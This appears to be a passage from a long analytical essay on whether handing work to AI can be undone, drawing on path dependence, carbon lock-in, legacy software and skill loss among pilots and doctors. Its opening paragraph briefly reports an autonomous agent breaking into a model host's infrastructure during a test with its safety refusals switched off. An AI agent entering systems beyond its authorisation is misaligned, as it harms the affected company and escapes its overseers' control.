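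A break-in during the summer of 2026 was easier to trace, but only with the operator's help. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had entered part of its production infrastructure. The company could not identify the model or its operator. According to the security software company Elcomsoft, OpenAI said five days later that the agent was its own and had been running an internal test with its cyber safety refusals switched off. That was quick, but a break-in at one company on a known date is much closer to a car crash than to the slow decline of a district's shops.

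### Institutions act in time

Regulators have sometimes acted quickly enough. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, after which regulators introduced new curbs on trading. Automated trading is thought to have played a part in the crash. Self-driving cars are a better example of work returning to people. American regulators gathered evidence and set standards while keeping the power to revoke a company's licence. When Cruise lost its licence, there were still few driverless cars and plenty of human drivers. In such sectors, a government can act without a new law because many existing rules apply whether or not a company uses AI.

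Elsewhere the record is worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede. "We are not great at normal policymaking", they wrote in May 2026 for the Knight First Amendment Institute, blaming the veto points and procedures that have built up in the United States over decades. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that they and their opponents both want, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. State legislatures did more, considering about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passing dozens.

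*Radical Optionality* similarly objects that regulatory institutions built for slower technological change struggle to keep up, and that delay has its own risks. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments should prepare before harm occurs and spread authority over several regulators, so that one slow agency does not hold everything up. They also argue that emergency powers over AI companies would be worse, since governments would demand more such powers with each new technology.

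Their reply is less convincing because the same institutions also cause much of the slowness they rely on. In their guide, they illustrate the barriers to adoption with American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are plain. An institution that takes decades to adopt a better system may take just as long to remove a bad one, and in the window model a slower pace did not help a government whose response slowed as much. Timely action is therefore most likely where a regulator can already suspend a system's use, and much less likely where a legislature would first have to create that power.

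### Two premises left open

Even if a regulator is ready to act in time, people still need an alternative they can afford. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying tasks for AI and controlling how it does them. This would keep people in charge but would not guarantee that they could still do the tasks themselves.

How easily people can take work back from AI may depend a lot on decisions they made long before, as radiology shows. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, that projections now show the profession growing for decades. If medical schools had taken Hinton's advice, a hospital that wanted to stop using AI to read its scans would now have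 far fewer radiologists to hire.

Finally, the people with the power to reverse delegation must want to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the systemic risks of AI to people and organisations that use it to advance their own interests, and some of these organisations will decide whether to give it up. Others may want to give it up but find it difficult. A July 2026 essay by Narayanan and Akash Kapur, listed in *At a glance*, is about the risk that AI companies will lock in their business customers.

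## Path dependence: how early adoption fixes later choices

A bank that has replaced its loan officers with scoring software may struggle to bring them back, mainly because of changes outside the bank. If most lenders use the software, credit agencies, training courses and customers will have adapted to it, and an officer who takes three days over a file will fit in badly with all of them. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that today's options depend on the order of past choices, including small or accidental ones. People can end up with an arrangement that few of them would choose afresh, even though nobody made a foolish decision.

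### Increasing returns

Path dependence is strongest when an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, a property called increasing returns. Many options become less attractive instead. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites, which limits its spread. The economist W. Brian Arthur argued that technologies often have increasing returns, first in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and then in a 1989 article.

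One source of increasing returns is learning by using. Engineers improved supersonic aircraft quickly after gaining experience with them in flight, and a software company finds faults in its credit model as more banks run it. Another source is compatibility. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the lines it connects to use it. For a standard such as which side of the road to drive on, nearly all the value comes from other people making the same choice.

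Expectations can have the same effect before anyone has adopted anything. Arthur thought that beliefs about which standard will prevail could be self-fulfilling even with little basis. For example, students who expect banks to stop hiring loan officers will train for something else, and a bank that later wants officers will struggle to find them.

### Arthur's model with numbers

In Arthur's model, users arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. In this example, users value their preferred option at 8 and the other at 5, and each earlier adopter of an option adds 0.1 to its value.

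| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who prefer A | 8 + 0.1 × number using A | 5 + 0.1 × number using B |
| Users who prefer B | 5 + 0.1 × number using A | 8 + 0.1 × number using B |

At first, everyone follows their own taste. Suppose a person values A at 5 and B at 8, plus 0.1 for each existing user. If A has 40 users and B has 20, A is worth 5 + 4 = 9 to this person and B is worth 8 + 2 = 10, so they choose B. If A has 55 users and B has 20, A is worth 10.5 and B is still worth 10, so the same person chooses A.

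Newcomers who prefer B start choosing A when A's lead in adopters outweighs the difference in taste. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the model, gives the threshold as that difference divided by the value each adopter adds, which here is (8 − 5) / 0.1 = 30. Once A leads by more than 30 adopters, every newcomer chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 30 ahead.

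Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. The lead will eventually cross one of the two thresholds, but nobody can know in advance which. Crossing takes more than 900 arrivals on average in this example. Early luck matters a lot, since a lead of ten users gives A about a two-in-three chance of taking the whole market.

The timing of policy matters for the same reason. Suppose a government pays 1 to everyone who chooses B. If it pays from the start, A needs a lead of more than 40 to win over people who prefer B, while B needs a lead of just over 20 to win over people who prefer A. A's chance of winning falls from a half to about a third. If the government waits until A leads by 100, newcomers who prefer B already get 7 more from A, so a payment of 1 doesn't change their choice. Arthur concluded that small subsidies cannot revive an excluded technology, while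 large ones may drive out the dominant one.

In lending, A could be scoring software and B loan officers. The model then describes banks that would rather use officers but buy software because so many others have. This depends on the software's advantages continuing to grow as more banks adopt it. If the software eventually stops improving with use, both options can survive in Arthur's analysis. His example is cotton spinning, where two kinds of machine shared the market into the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle more grades of cotton. Loan officers might similarly continue to handle unusual loans.

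Arthur thought the most common real case of lock-in was simpler than his model. People adopt a technology because it suits them, conditions change, and by then their equipment and habits have adjusted to it. His examples include the narrow gauge of British railways and the programming language FORTRAN. This kind of lock-in resembles the hysteresis that Dixit described, and it can happen without an early chance event.

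### The keyboard and its critics

The best-known example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 to stop his machine's typing bars from jamming. Employers bought QWERTY machines, and teachers taught typists to use them. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a keyboard that he said was faster and easier to learn, but few people adopted it.

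In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists were stuck with QWERTY even though the Dvorak keyboard was better. In his account, Dvorak machines were hard to find because so few typists had learned the layout, and that scarcity kept others from learning it. He repeated a claim, based on a US Navy study from the Second World War, that typists retrained on Dvorak would work fast enough to recover the cost of retraining within ten days.

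Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, disputed the evidence. According to Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular account of the critique, the two economists searched several major libraries for the Navy study before finding a copy held by an organisation that promoted the Dvorak keyboard. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28% from a starting speed of 29 words a minute.

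The comparison was unfair, however. The researchers measured the Dvorak group's progress from its first test to its last, but for the QWERTY group they averaged the first four tests and the last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The report also did not explain how the Navy had chosen the typists. According to the researcher who ran a later government test, the experiment was run by Dvorak, who owned the patent.

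These flaws remove the main evidence that QWERTY is much worse for typists than the alternatives, though they don't prove it is as good as any of them. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute another popular example, VHS's victory over Sony's Betamax video recorders. Betamax had a near-monopoly in the United States for almost two years, but VHS used a larger cassette that could record for longer, and it was outselling Betamax within months of its American launch in 1977. An early lead is not decisive while the market is young and buyers can see an advantage they care about in a rival product.

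### When is lock-in a mistake?

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In lending, they would look like this:

- **First degree:** A bank picks one of two equally good programs, and leaving it later would be expensive. The early choice has lasting effects but does no harm.
- **Second degree:** The bank picks the program that seems better, and years later it turns out to be worse. Nobody could have known this at the time.
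- **Third degree:** The better option was known and achievable, but banks still ended up with the worse one.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence shows that markets choose badly when they could have chosen well, and that it requires very restrictive conditions. They test the idea on another of Arthur's examples, in which the first user gets 10 from A and 4 from B, but B becomes the better choice once there are more than 30 users. The first user picks A, and each choice of A makes it more attractive to the next user, so nobody ever tries B.

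They object that if users know these figures and expect a large market, they will all foresee that B is better and choose it. If only one person knows, that person can buy the rights to B, pay the first user a little over 6 to choose it, and recover the money from later users. For a bad outcome to persist, anyone who knows B is better must fail to profit from knowing it, and the other users must consider only their immediate payoff.

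This argument is good for products that someone owns, but weaker when the alternative to the software is human work. A software company can sell its credit model cheaply to win early customers, but nobody owns the skill of judging a loan application, so nobody could subsidise it in the hope of later profit. Arthur's basic model leaves out such tactics, so it probably understates how strongly adopters are drawn to delegation.

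The distinction between the second and third degrees also matters less for reversal than for judging markets. Liebowitz and Margolis call second-degree outcomes "regrettable and costly to change". A bank that learns in year ten that its software is worse than its old officers will find it just as hard to go back whether or not anyone could have warned it in year one. Liebowitz and Margolis also count staying put as efficient if arranging a joint return would cost more than the return is worth, so an outcome they call efficient can still be practically irreversible.

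So the critics have a strong case that economists have exaggerated how often markets choose the wrong technology, but they do not deny that early choices can be expensive to undo. Arthur's theory remains influential. His 1989 article has more than 13,000 citations, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*. The theory shows how lock-in could happen, but it is not evidence that any particular delegation is locked in.

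### Leaving together

People can escape a shared standard if they all leave at once. Arthur illustrated lock-in with an island where each driver chooses a side of the road. Once nearly everyone drives on the left, a modest reward won't persuade any one driver to switch to the right, so a government that wants the change needs some other method.

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Its neighbours Norway and Finland already drove on the right. Voters had rejected the change by a large majority in a 1955 referendum, but parliament ordered it in 1963. The authorities spent about four years preparing, which included altering road signs, junctions and buses. On 3 September 1967 they stopped most traffic overnight, and at five in the morning everyone moved to the right.

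Replacing LIBOR took longer. LIBOR was an interest-rate benchmark based on what large banks estimated they would pay to borrow from one another, and loans and other financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars referred to it. Banks had manipulated their estimates, and the lending those estimates were meant to reflect had dwindled. In July 2017 the head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced that after 2021 the agency would no longer use its powers to make banks submit estimates. Most versions of LIBOR ended at the end of 2021 and the main US dollar ones in June 2023, almost six years after the announcement. Regulators and industry groups had to agree on new benchmarks and rewrite contracts, and in 2022 the US Congress passed a law for contracts that had no workable replacement rate.

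Sweden's switch to right-hand driving and the replacement of LIBOR both succeeded because an authority could set a date for everyone and a replacement was ready. An order to every bank to stop using scoring software would be harder to carry out because the banks might no longer have people who knew how to assess a loan, whereas Swedish drivers already knew how to drive. Neither the Swedish switch nor the LIBOR replacement involved giving a task back to people. The new benchmarks rely less on human judgement than LIBOR did, since administrators calculate them from actual transactions instead of bankers' estimates.

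### A model of delegation to AI

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's theory to people who use AI. Some users check its answers or work through the reasoning themselves, while others accept whatever it produces unless an error is obvious. Hila calls it "delegation lock-in" when careful users give up checking because they can't keep pace with a majority who don't check.

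The argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone would be better off if nobody did. For example, two banks can each check their software's decisions or accept them unchecked. Each bank saves money by not checking, whatever the other does, but if neither checks, errors spread and both end up worse off than if both had checked. Hila assumes this ranking of outcomes rather than deriving it from observation, and the trap follows from that assumption.

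Hila then changes Arthur's formula for the value of an option. With *n* people delegating, each of them gets

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*) / *C* + *r* × *n*

where *P* is the quality of the result, *C* is the effort it takes, and *r* is the benefit from each other person who makes the same choice. In Arthur's version, popularity only adds value. In Hila's, quality falls once enough people delegate, because errors accumulate and people become worse at spotting them.

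Suppose, with invented figures, that a way of working is worth its quality divided by the effort it takes, and that delegation is worth an extra *r* = 0.01 for each person who delegates. Careful checking has a quality of 9 and takes an effort of 3, so it is worth 3. Delegation takes an effort of 1. When 100 people delegate, its quality is 8 and it is worth 8 + 1 = 9 to each of them. When 500 delegate, its quality has fallen to 4, but it is still worth 4 + 5 = 9. The work is half as good, but nobody has a reason to go back to checking, which is still worth only 3.

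The result depends heavily on *r*. Suppose quality drops to 2 when 800 people delegate. If *r* is 0.01, delegation is worth 10 and everyone stays, but if *r* is 0.001, it is worth 2.8, less than careful checking, so people start to leave. Hila does not estimate *r* or how fast quality falls, and the paper has no data or simulation. It is also unclear how much delegation produces this kind of benefit. A bank that suffers when its rivals delegate does not necessarily gain from their delegation if it delegates too.

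Delegation lock-in is only one of three outcomes that Hila considers plausible. In another, a persistent minority of careful users keeps the rest from delegating entirely. In the third, organisations impose rules such as audits and disclosure, which make careless delegation less rewarding. Hila adds that lock-in itself may break down if undetected errors multiply. The paper describes a trap that could form and gives reasons to think that rules could prevent it, but it does not show that the trap exists.

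Other work on AI and path dependence is at a similarly early stage. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists path dependencies among the mechanisms that could amplify AI's environmental harm. It bases this on a literature review and six expert interviews, which it presents as illustrations rather than primary evidence.

### Supplier or delegation

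Hila's example of a difficult switch is a user who wants to leave an integrated package of storage, computing and applications for cheaper services that offer more privacy. The user stays because the package is familiar, its parts work together, and colleagues would have to move too. The user is locked in to a supplier, not to delegation itself.

A bank comes to depend on a particular AI supplier because, for example, its staff know one program and its records are kept in that program's format. Its dependence on delegating work to AI at all comes from industry-wide changes, such as customers expecting an answer in seconds and students no longer training as loan officers. Frequent changes of AI supplier would therefore be weak evidence that firms could manage without AI.

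New lenders would provide the clearest evidence of lock-in to delegation itself, because old contracts and past spending on equipment cannot explain their choices. If a new lender's managers would prefer loan officers in a market where other banks used them, but buy software because no other bank still uses loan officers, they are in the same position as the late adopters in Arthur's model.

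## Sunk infrastructure and the case of fossil fuels

If a bank stops using its scoring software after many years, it cannot recover the money it spent building the software, connecting it to customer records and training staff. Economists call such spending a sunk cost, and it can keep an old system running long after a better one exists. Researchers have measured this effect most closely in power stations and other equipment that burns fossil fuels.

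### The running-cost rule

Suppose an old power station makes electricity for 40 a unit in fuel, wages and repairs, and building it added another 25. A modern station would cost 50 a unit, including construction. Anyone starting from nothing would build the modern station, at 50 instead of 65. But the owner of the old station will keep it, because closing it saves only 40 and replacing it costs 50. The old station will keep running until the full cost of a new one falls below 40.

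The owner reasons correctly, ignoring the 25 and comparing only future costs. Someone who committed the sunk-cost fallacy would carry on *because* they had already spent money, and might keep the old station even when a new one cost 35.

As the old station ages, repairs eventually make it worth replacing. If worn boilers add 15 a unit in repairs, running it costs 55 and the owner replaces it. A tax can bring the replacement forward. Suppose the station's smoke does 20 of damage per unit to its neighbours. The total cost of running it is then 60 a unit, more than that of a clean new station, but the owner doesn't pay the 20. A tax of just over 10 a unit would be enough to make the owner switch.

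The same rule applies to a bank's software. Suppose the software costs 6 per application to run, or 10 with its development included. Loan officers who cost 8 per application would have been cheaper before the bank bought the software, but afterwards they cost more than running it. Officers who cost 30 would be more expensive either way, so sunk cost would not explain why the bank keeps the software. Sunk cost holds delegation in place only when the human alternative costs more than running the software but less than developing and running it.

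### Carbon lock-in

Unruh (2000) argued in *Understanding carbon lock-in* that industrial countries were stuck with fossil fuels because their technologies and institutions had developed together. In his account of electricity, a regulator approves a new power station, and the larger system makes power cheaper and more reliable. More households connect, inventors devise new appliances, demand rises, and the regulator approves another station. Similarly, drivers pay fuel taxes that governments spend on more roads, which attract more drivers.

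Finance strengthens the loop. Between 1952 and 1995, American companies paid for nearly 90% of their investment out of their own earnings, and Unruh reasoned that successful firms put this money into the technology they already knew. Government subsidies for fossil fuels, which an estimate he cites puts at $200 billion a year worldwide, strengthened the loop further.

Unruh offered a narrative and did not test it with a formal model. He called lock-in persistent but not permanent. People moved from whale oil to gas and then to electric light, and he expected carbon-based systems to delay their successors without stopping them. In a sequel, Unruh (2002) argued that breaking the lock-in may require forces from outside the system.

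*Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) divides lock-in into three kinds. Infrastructural lock-in comes from long-lived equipment and structures, including those that burn no fuel themselves, such as pipelines and street layouts. Institutional lock-in comes from laws, agencies and subsidies, which people who gain from them usually create on purpose. Behavioural lock-in comes from habits, such as driving to work. Each kind reinforces the others, so a city that builds a railway may still have planning rules and residents' habits that favour the car.

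Lock-in can also protect a change that people want. Germany passed a law that rewarded investment in renewable power, and the firms that grew up around it lobbied to keep it. Traditional power companies tried and failed to overturn the policy, and their failure reassured investors and brought faster growth.

Seto and colleagues also report the carbon price needed to retire equipment early, at which running the old equipment costs as much as buying and running a clean replacement. For coal power stations, this price can be up to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide. For petrol and diesel cars it is more than $1,000, because a new car is expensive relative to the fuel it saves. However, cars wear out much sooner than power stations, so a government that misses one chance to influence which cars people buy gets another fairly soon.

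### Committed emissions

Researchers can quantify infrastructural lock-in by estimating committed emissions, the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if it runs to the end of its normal life. For example, a coal station that opened in 2008, emits 4 million tonnes a year and has a 40-year life would have had 30 years left at the end of 2018, and so committed emissions of 120 million tonnes.

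*Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much carbon dioxide the world's energy infrastructure, as it stood in 2018, would emit over the rest of its life. Assuming lifetimes of 40 years for power stations and industrial boilers and 15 years for cars, and the same intensity of use as in the past, the total is 658 billion tonnes. Power stations then planned or under construction would add 188 billion. To keep a 50% to 66% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, the world could emit only another 420 to 580 billion tonnes, so the existing equipment alone would exceed the limit if used as assumed.

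The International Energy Agency reached a similar result with its own country-by-country analysis. Axios (2020) reported its finding that existing equipment and plants under construction would lead to 1.65 °C of warming if people ran them as before. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, has since used the same kind of calculation.

The total depends heavily on how long equipment lasts and how hard its owners run it:

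| What differs | Estimate from Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Power and industrial plants run for 20 years at 20% of capacity | 226 billion tonnes |
| Past lifetimes and use | 658 billion tonnes |
| Power and industrial plants run for 60 years at 80% of capacity | 1,479 billion tonnes |

Industry and road transport emitted almost the same amount in 2018, about 6 billion tonnes each. Yet industry's committed emissions were 162 billion tonnes, compared with 64 billion for all transport, mainly because vehicles last about a third as long as industrial equipment.

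Early retirement would also cost owners much less in some sectors than in others. Power and industrial plants accounted for 519 billion tonnes of the committed emissions but only about $5 trillion of the $22 trillion that all the equipment was worth. That is roughly $10 of equipment per committed tonne, compared with over $200 for transport. These figures count only what owners would lose on the old equipment, not the price of replacing it, so they are lower limits on the cost of change.

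In late 2025, the Global Carbon Project's annual account of emissions put the remaining 1.5 °C budget at 170 billion tonnes, or four years of emissions at the current rate. Even if every tonne emitted in the seven years after 2018 had come out of the 658 billion, about 360 billion would be left, twice the budget. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu et al., 2026) projects that the budget will run out by 2029.

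Owners are still building coal stations but using them less. China's coal capacity grew by 6% in 2025 while the electricity it produced fell by 1.2%, according to Carbon Brief's *New coal plants hit 10 year global high in 2025*. The average Chinese coal station therefore ran almost 7% less. Worldwide, capacity grew by 3.5% and output fell by 0.6%, according to IET's *Worldwide growth in coal plants continued in 2025 despite lower generation*.

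The running-cost rule explains much of this. Wind and solar farms cost almost nothing to run once built, so their power displaces coal whenever it is available, and coal stations stay open for the hours when it isn't. A commitment is therefore a forecast of what owners will do if nothing changes, and they can partly undo it without closing any stations. However, a coal station kept ready can also return to full use if wind and solar power fall short.

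### How Britain gave up coal power

Britain opened the world's first public coal-fired power station in London in 1882 and closed its last, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, on 30 September 2024. Most of the decline took only four years. Government energy statistics give these shares for the United Kingdom:

| Year | Coal's share of electricity | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39% | Last full year before the carbon tax |
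| 2013 | 36% | A tax on power stations' carbon emissions begins at about £5 a tonne |
| 2014 | 30% | The tax rises to almost £10 |
| 2015 | 22% | The tax rises to £18, and ministers propose ending coal power by 2025 |
| 2016 | 9% | Gas prices are low, and several coal stations close |
| 2018 | 5% | The government confirms the 2025 deadline |
| 2020 | 2% | |
| 2023 | 1% | |
| 2024 | Under 1% | The last station closes, a year earlier than first planned |

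The stations were old. Ratcliffe had opened in the late 1960s, and owners had long since recovered the cost of building most of the others. Seto and colleagues distinguish between stranded investment, the building cost an owner has not yet recovered, and stranded profit, the future earnings the owner gives up. Early closure in Britain mostly stranded profit. European pollution rules then made the old stations more expensive to keep open. Stations whose owners did not want to fit sulphur-removal equipment had to close by the end of 2015, or earlier if they used up a fixed allowance of running hours.

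The carbon tax also raised the cost of coal power more than that of gas power. A coal station emits roughly 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity, and a modern gas station roughly 0.4. At £18 a tonne, the tax added about £16 per megawatt-hour to the cost of coal power and £7 to gas power. This made coal £9 per megawatt-hour more expensive relative to gas, just as gas was becoming cheap. Power companies already owned enough gas stations, many of them underused, so they could switch without building new ones. Gas rose from about 30% of British electricity in 2015 to 42% in 2016, which accounts for nearly all of coal's fall that year.

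Subsidies for wind and solar power, and lower demand for electricity, then kept coal from returning. Because these changes overlapped, it is hard to separate the effect of the carbon tax from the others. Some of the stations would have closed anyway, and the tax might have had much less effect if gas had been expensive.

*Forecasting coal power plant retirement ages and lock-in with random forest regression* measures how locked in a country is by the age of its coal stations, coal's share of its electricity and the total size of the fleet. In 2012 Britain still depended heavily on coal, but its stations were old, which made them easier to close. In 2018 the average coal station was 11 years old in China and 12 in India, compared with 33 in the European Union and 40 in the United States. China would have to close stations with decades of life left, which is harder than what Britain did.

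Britain's exit from coal reversed only the use of that fuel to generate electricity. Gas still produced about 30% of the country's electricity in 2024 and heated most of its homes. People kept using electric lights and cookers, and the grid funded by coal power continued to carry electricity from other sources. The emissions from 142 years of coal power remain in the atmosphere.

Britain moved from one kind of machine to another rather than back to an older way of doing things. The case is therefore good evidence that people can abandon expensive, widely used infrastructure within about a decade, but poor evidence that they could take a task back from machines.

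A decision made in 2022 more closely resembles taking a task back. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine threatened gas supplies, the government paid the owners of several coal units to keep them available through the winter. It could do so only because the units were still standing and staffed. Now that the last station has closed and its owner can dismantle it, a similar decision would require building a new station.

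### Data centres and chips

Lessons from power stations may not apply to AI. Goldstein (2022), in *Unlocking lock in and path dependency*, notes that people have used the idea of lock-in too little outside infrastructure. Delegation to AI involves a great deal of infrastructure, but also software, staff and habits, which may behave differently.

The sums are large enough to matter. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Not all of this is for AI. Schön and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that global data centre power demand could rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030, with AI accounting for around 70% of the total.

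A bank that rents AI by the month has no money sunk in data centres, but the data centre owner's sunk costs affect the price the bank pays. Suppose an hour of computing costs the owner 10, of which 4 is the cost of running the machines. If customers start to leave, the owner can cut the price to just above 4 and still do better than by switching the machines off. If the owner goes bankrupt, whoever buys the data centre cheaply can do the same. So an overbuilt AI industry could make delegation cheaper just when banks were thinking of giving it up.

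This effect should fade fairly quickly, because chips don't last long. The large cloud companies write off their servers over roughly five or six years. After that, the owner has to buy new ones and needs a price that covers the full 10. In this respect chips are more like cars than coal stations. An owner may replace them even earlier, once the full cost of a newer chip falls below the cost of the electricity the old one uses to do the same work. This would probably make AI cheaper, so it would not bring the loan officers back.

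The buildings, power lines and power stations last for decades, but they are less tied to AI. A power line to a data centre could serve a factory, and a data centre could run other kinds of software. They may, however, lock in pollution. The Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition that promotes the shift to clean energy, reports that data centres in the United States account for half of all new contracts for clean energy and for the largest increase in new fossil fuel capacity. A gas-fired power station built for a data centre in 2026 would still have decades to run after several generations of chips had been replaced.

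### Old software

Government software can stay in use for decades. By the time Unruh wrote, the United States had spent nearly two decades and more than $41 billion on modernising its air traffic control system without replacing the outdated designs. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, identified ten critical systems in need of modernisation that were between 8 and 51 years old. Britain's National Audit Office found that government departments were using at least 228 outdated systems in March 2024.

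The running-cost rule cannot fully explain this, since many of these systems are expensive to maintain and agencies have been willing to pay for new ones. Part of the problem is that nobody has a complete description of what an old program does. Programmers have added rules for special cases over the years, and other systems have come to depend on the results. The replacement has to reproduce all this while the old program stays in use. A failure can be costly. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts, and regulators later fined the bank almost £49 million.

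A bank that lets AI agents handle loan applications from start to finish could end up in the same position if its pricing, fraud checks and reports to regulators all use the agents' output. Before bringing back loan officers, it would have to find out what else depended on the software. AI may make old programs cheaper to rewrite, but that would help the bank change its software more than it would help it operate without it.

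Still, the ageing systems are weak evidence about whether delegation can be revoked, since the agencies were trying to replace one computer system with another. Few if any wanted to return the work to clerks, and most could not have found enough clerks to do it.

### Offices and staff that no longer exist

Closing the loan department raises the cost of returning to human officers in a different way from buying software. While the department exists, its offices and its officers' training are sunk costs, which favours keeping people. Once the bank closes it, bringing people back means paying for both again.

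Suppose, with invented figures, that loan officers cost 30 per application while their department exists, and that rebuilding the department would add 15 for recruitment, training and offices. The software costs 20 per application to run, and developing it adds 8.

| Cost per application | Before the switch | After the switch | When the software needs replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 30 | 45 | 45 |
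| Software | 28 | 20 | 28 |
| Software's advantage | 2 | 25 | 17 |

The bank switches for a gain of 2. Afterwards, it would go back only if the software became worse by more than 25 per application, through higher prices, errors or fines. The sunk cost of the software accounts for 8 of the 25 and no longer counts once the software needs replacing. The loss of the department accounts for 15 and remains. In this example, losing the department does more than the software's sunk cost to keep the bank from going back, and it would still deter the bank if the data centres and chips behind the software were free.

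Different figures could reverse that order. A small lender might be able to hire two officers and rent a room within a month, while its software might be so entangled with its accounts that removing it would take years. But the bank can reconsider its software and chips each time they come up for renewal, whereas it never has to reconsider a department it has closed.

Britain avoided a cost like the 15 because its gas-fired power stations were already built and had spare capacity. A bank could protect itself in the same way by keeping a small loan department that handles, say, one application in twenty. If officers cost 2 more per application than the software, this reserve would add an average of 0.1 per application, which is cheap compared with 15. The department could not take over the other 95% of applications at once, but it could train the officers needed to handle them.

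## Lost skills and whether they can be rebuilt

When a bank hands its loan decisions to software, the skill of judging a borrower can disappear in three ways. Loan officers who move to other work get out of practice. People who would have become officers never learn the job. Eventually the training course closes and its teachers retire, so nobody can learn the skill even if they want to.

These losses take different amounts of time and money to undo. An officer who is out of practice may need a few weeks to recover, while a beginner needs years of training. A country that no longer teaches a skill must first find someone able to teach it. Researchers have mostly measured how well people perform soon after using AI, so they know more about faded or poorly learned skills than about skills a whole country has lost.

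### Less practice and harder cases

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argues that people who supervise automated industrial processes need more skill than before but get less practice. Designers automate the parts of a job that they understand and leave the rest to the operator. The operator mostly watches, and takes over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest. Similarly, a bank's software might decide the ordinary applications and pass the strange ones to an officer, but officers learn to recognise a strange application by reading hundreds of ordinary ones.

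Bainbridge also noticed that the operators of her time had once done the work by hand, and that later generations would not have. A bank's software may therefore seem well supervised for twenty years and then become much less so as the former loan officers retire, even if the software stays the same. She suggested letting operators take manual control briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator.

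Skills can start to decline before any automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that once people expect AI to take over a task, firms and workers have less reason to invest in learning it. They put their money into AI instead, which makes the expected change more likely. The paper's term for this is "anticipatory disinvestment".

Suppose training as a loan officer costs a student 60,000 in fees and lost earnings and then raises their pay by 10,000 a year. Leaving interest aside, the training pays off only if the job lasts more than six years. A student who expects software to take over in five years will choose another career, even if the software doesn't exist yet or turns out to work badly. Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, and a forecast does not always have this effect. For example, hospitals kept training radiologists after Hinton advised against it in 2016.

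### Do trained people lose their skill?

Airline pilots have worked with automation for longer than people in most professions. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots on routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still read their instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

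The study had a small sample and no record of how well the same pilots had flown before they relied on automation, so its results show which skills were weak but not how much the pilots had lost. Hand skills can also decline. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach and found that those with less recent practice, such as long-haul pilots, flew less precisely.

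The best-known study of AI and lost skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done *without* the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

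Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, lists several reasons for caution. The study was observational, and its report does not make clear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. It also omits how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, nor did the number of advanced ones, which matter most for cancer. However, some differences between the patients would have hidden a decline. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, and the fall in the detection rate remained after adjusting for sex and age.

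According to Scimex's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, a press release about the study, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with the software. Oddly, this is lower than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Their skill may have fallen so far that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the fall has nothing to do with skill. The difference is also small enough to be chance.

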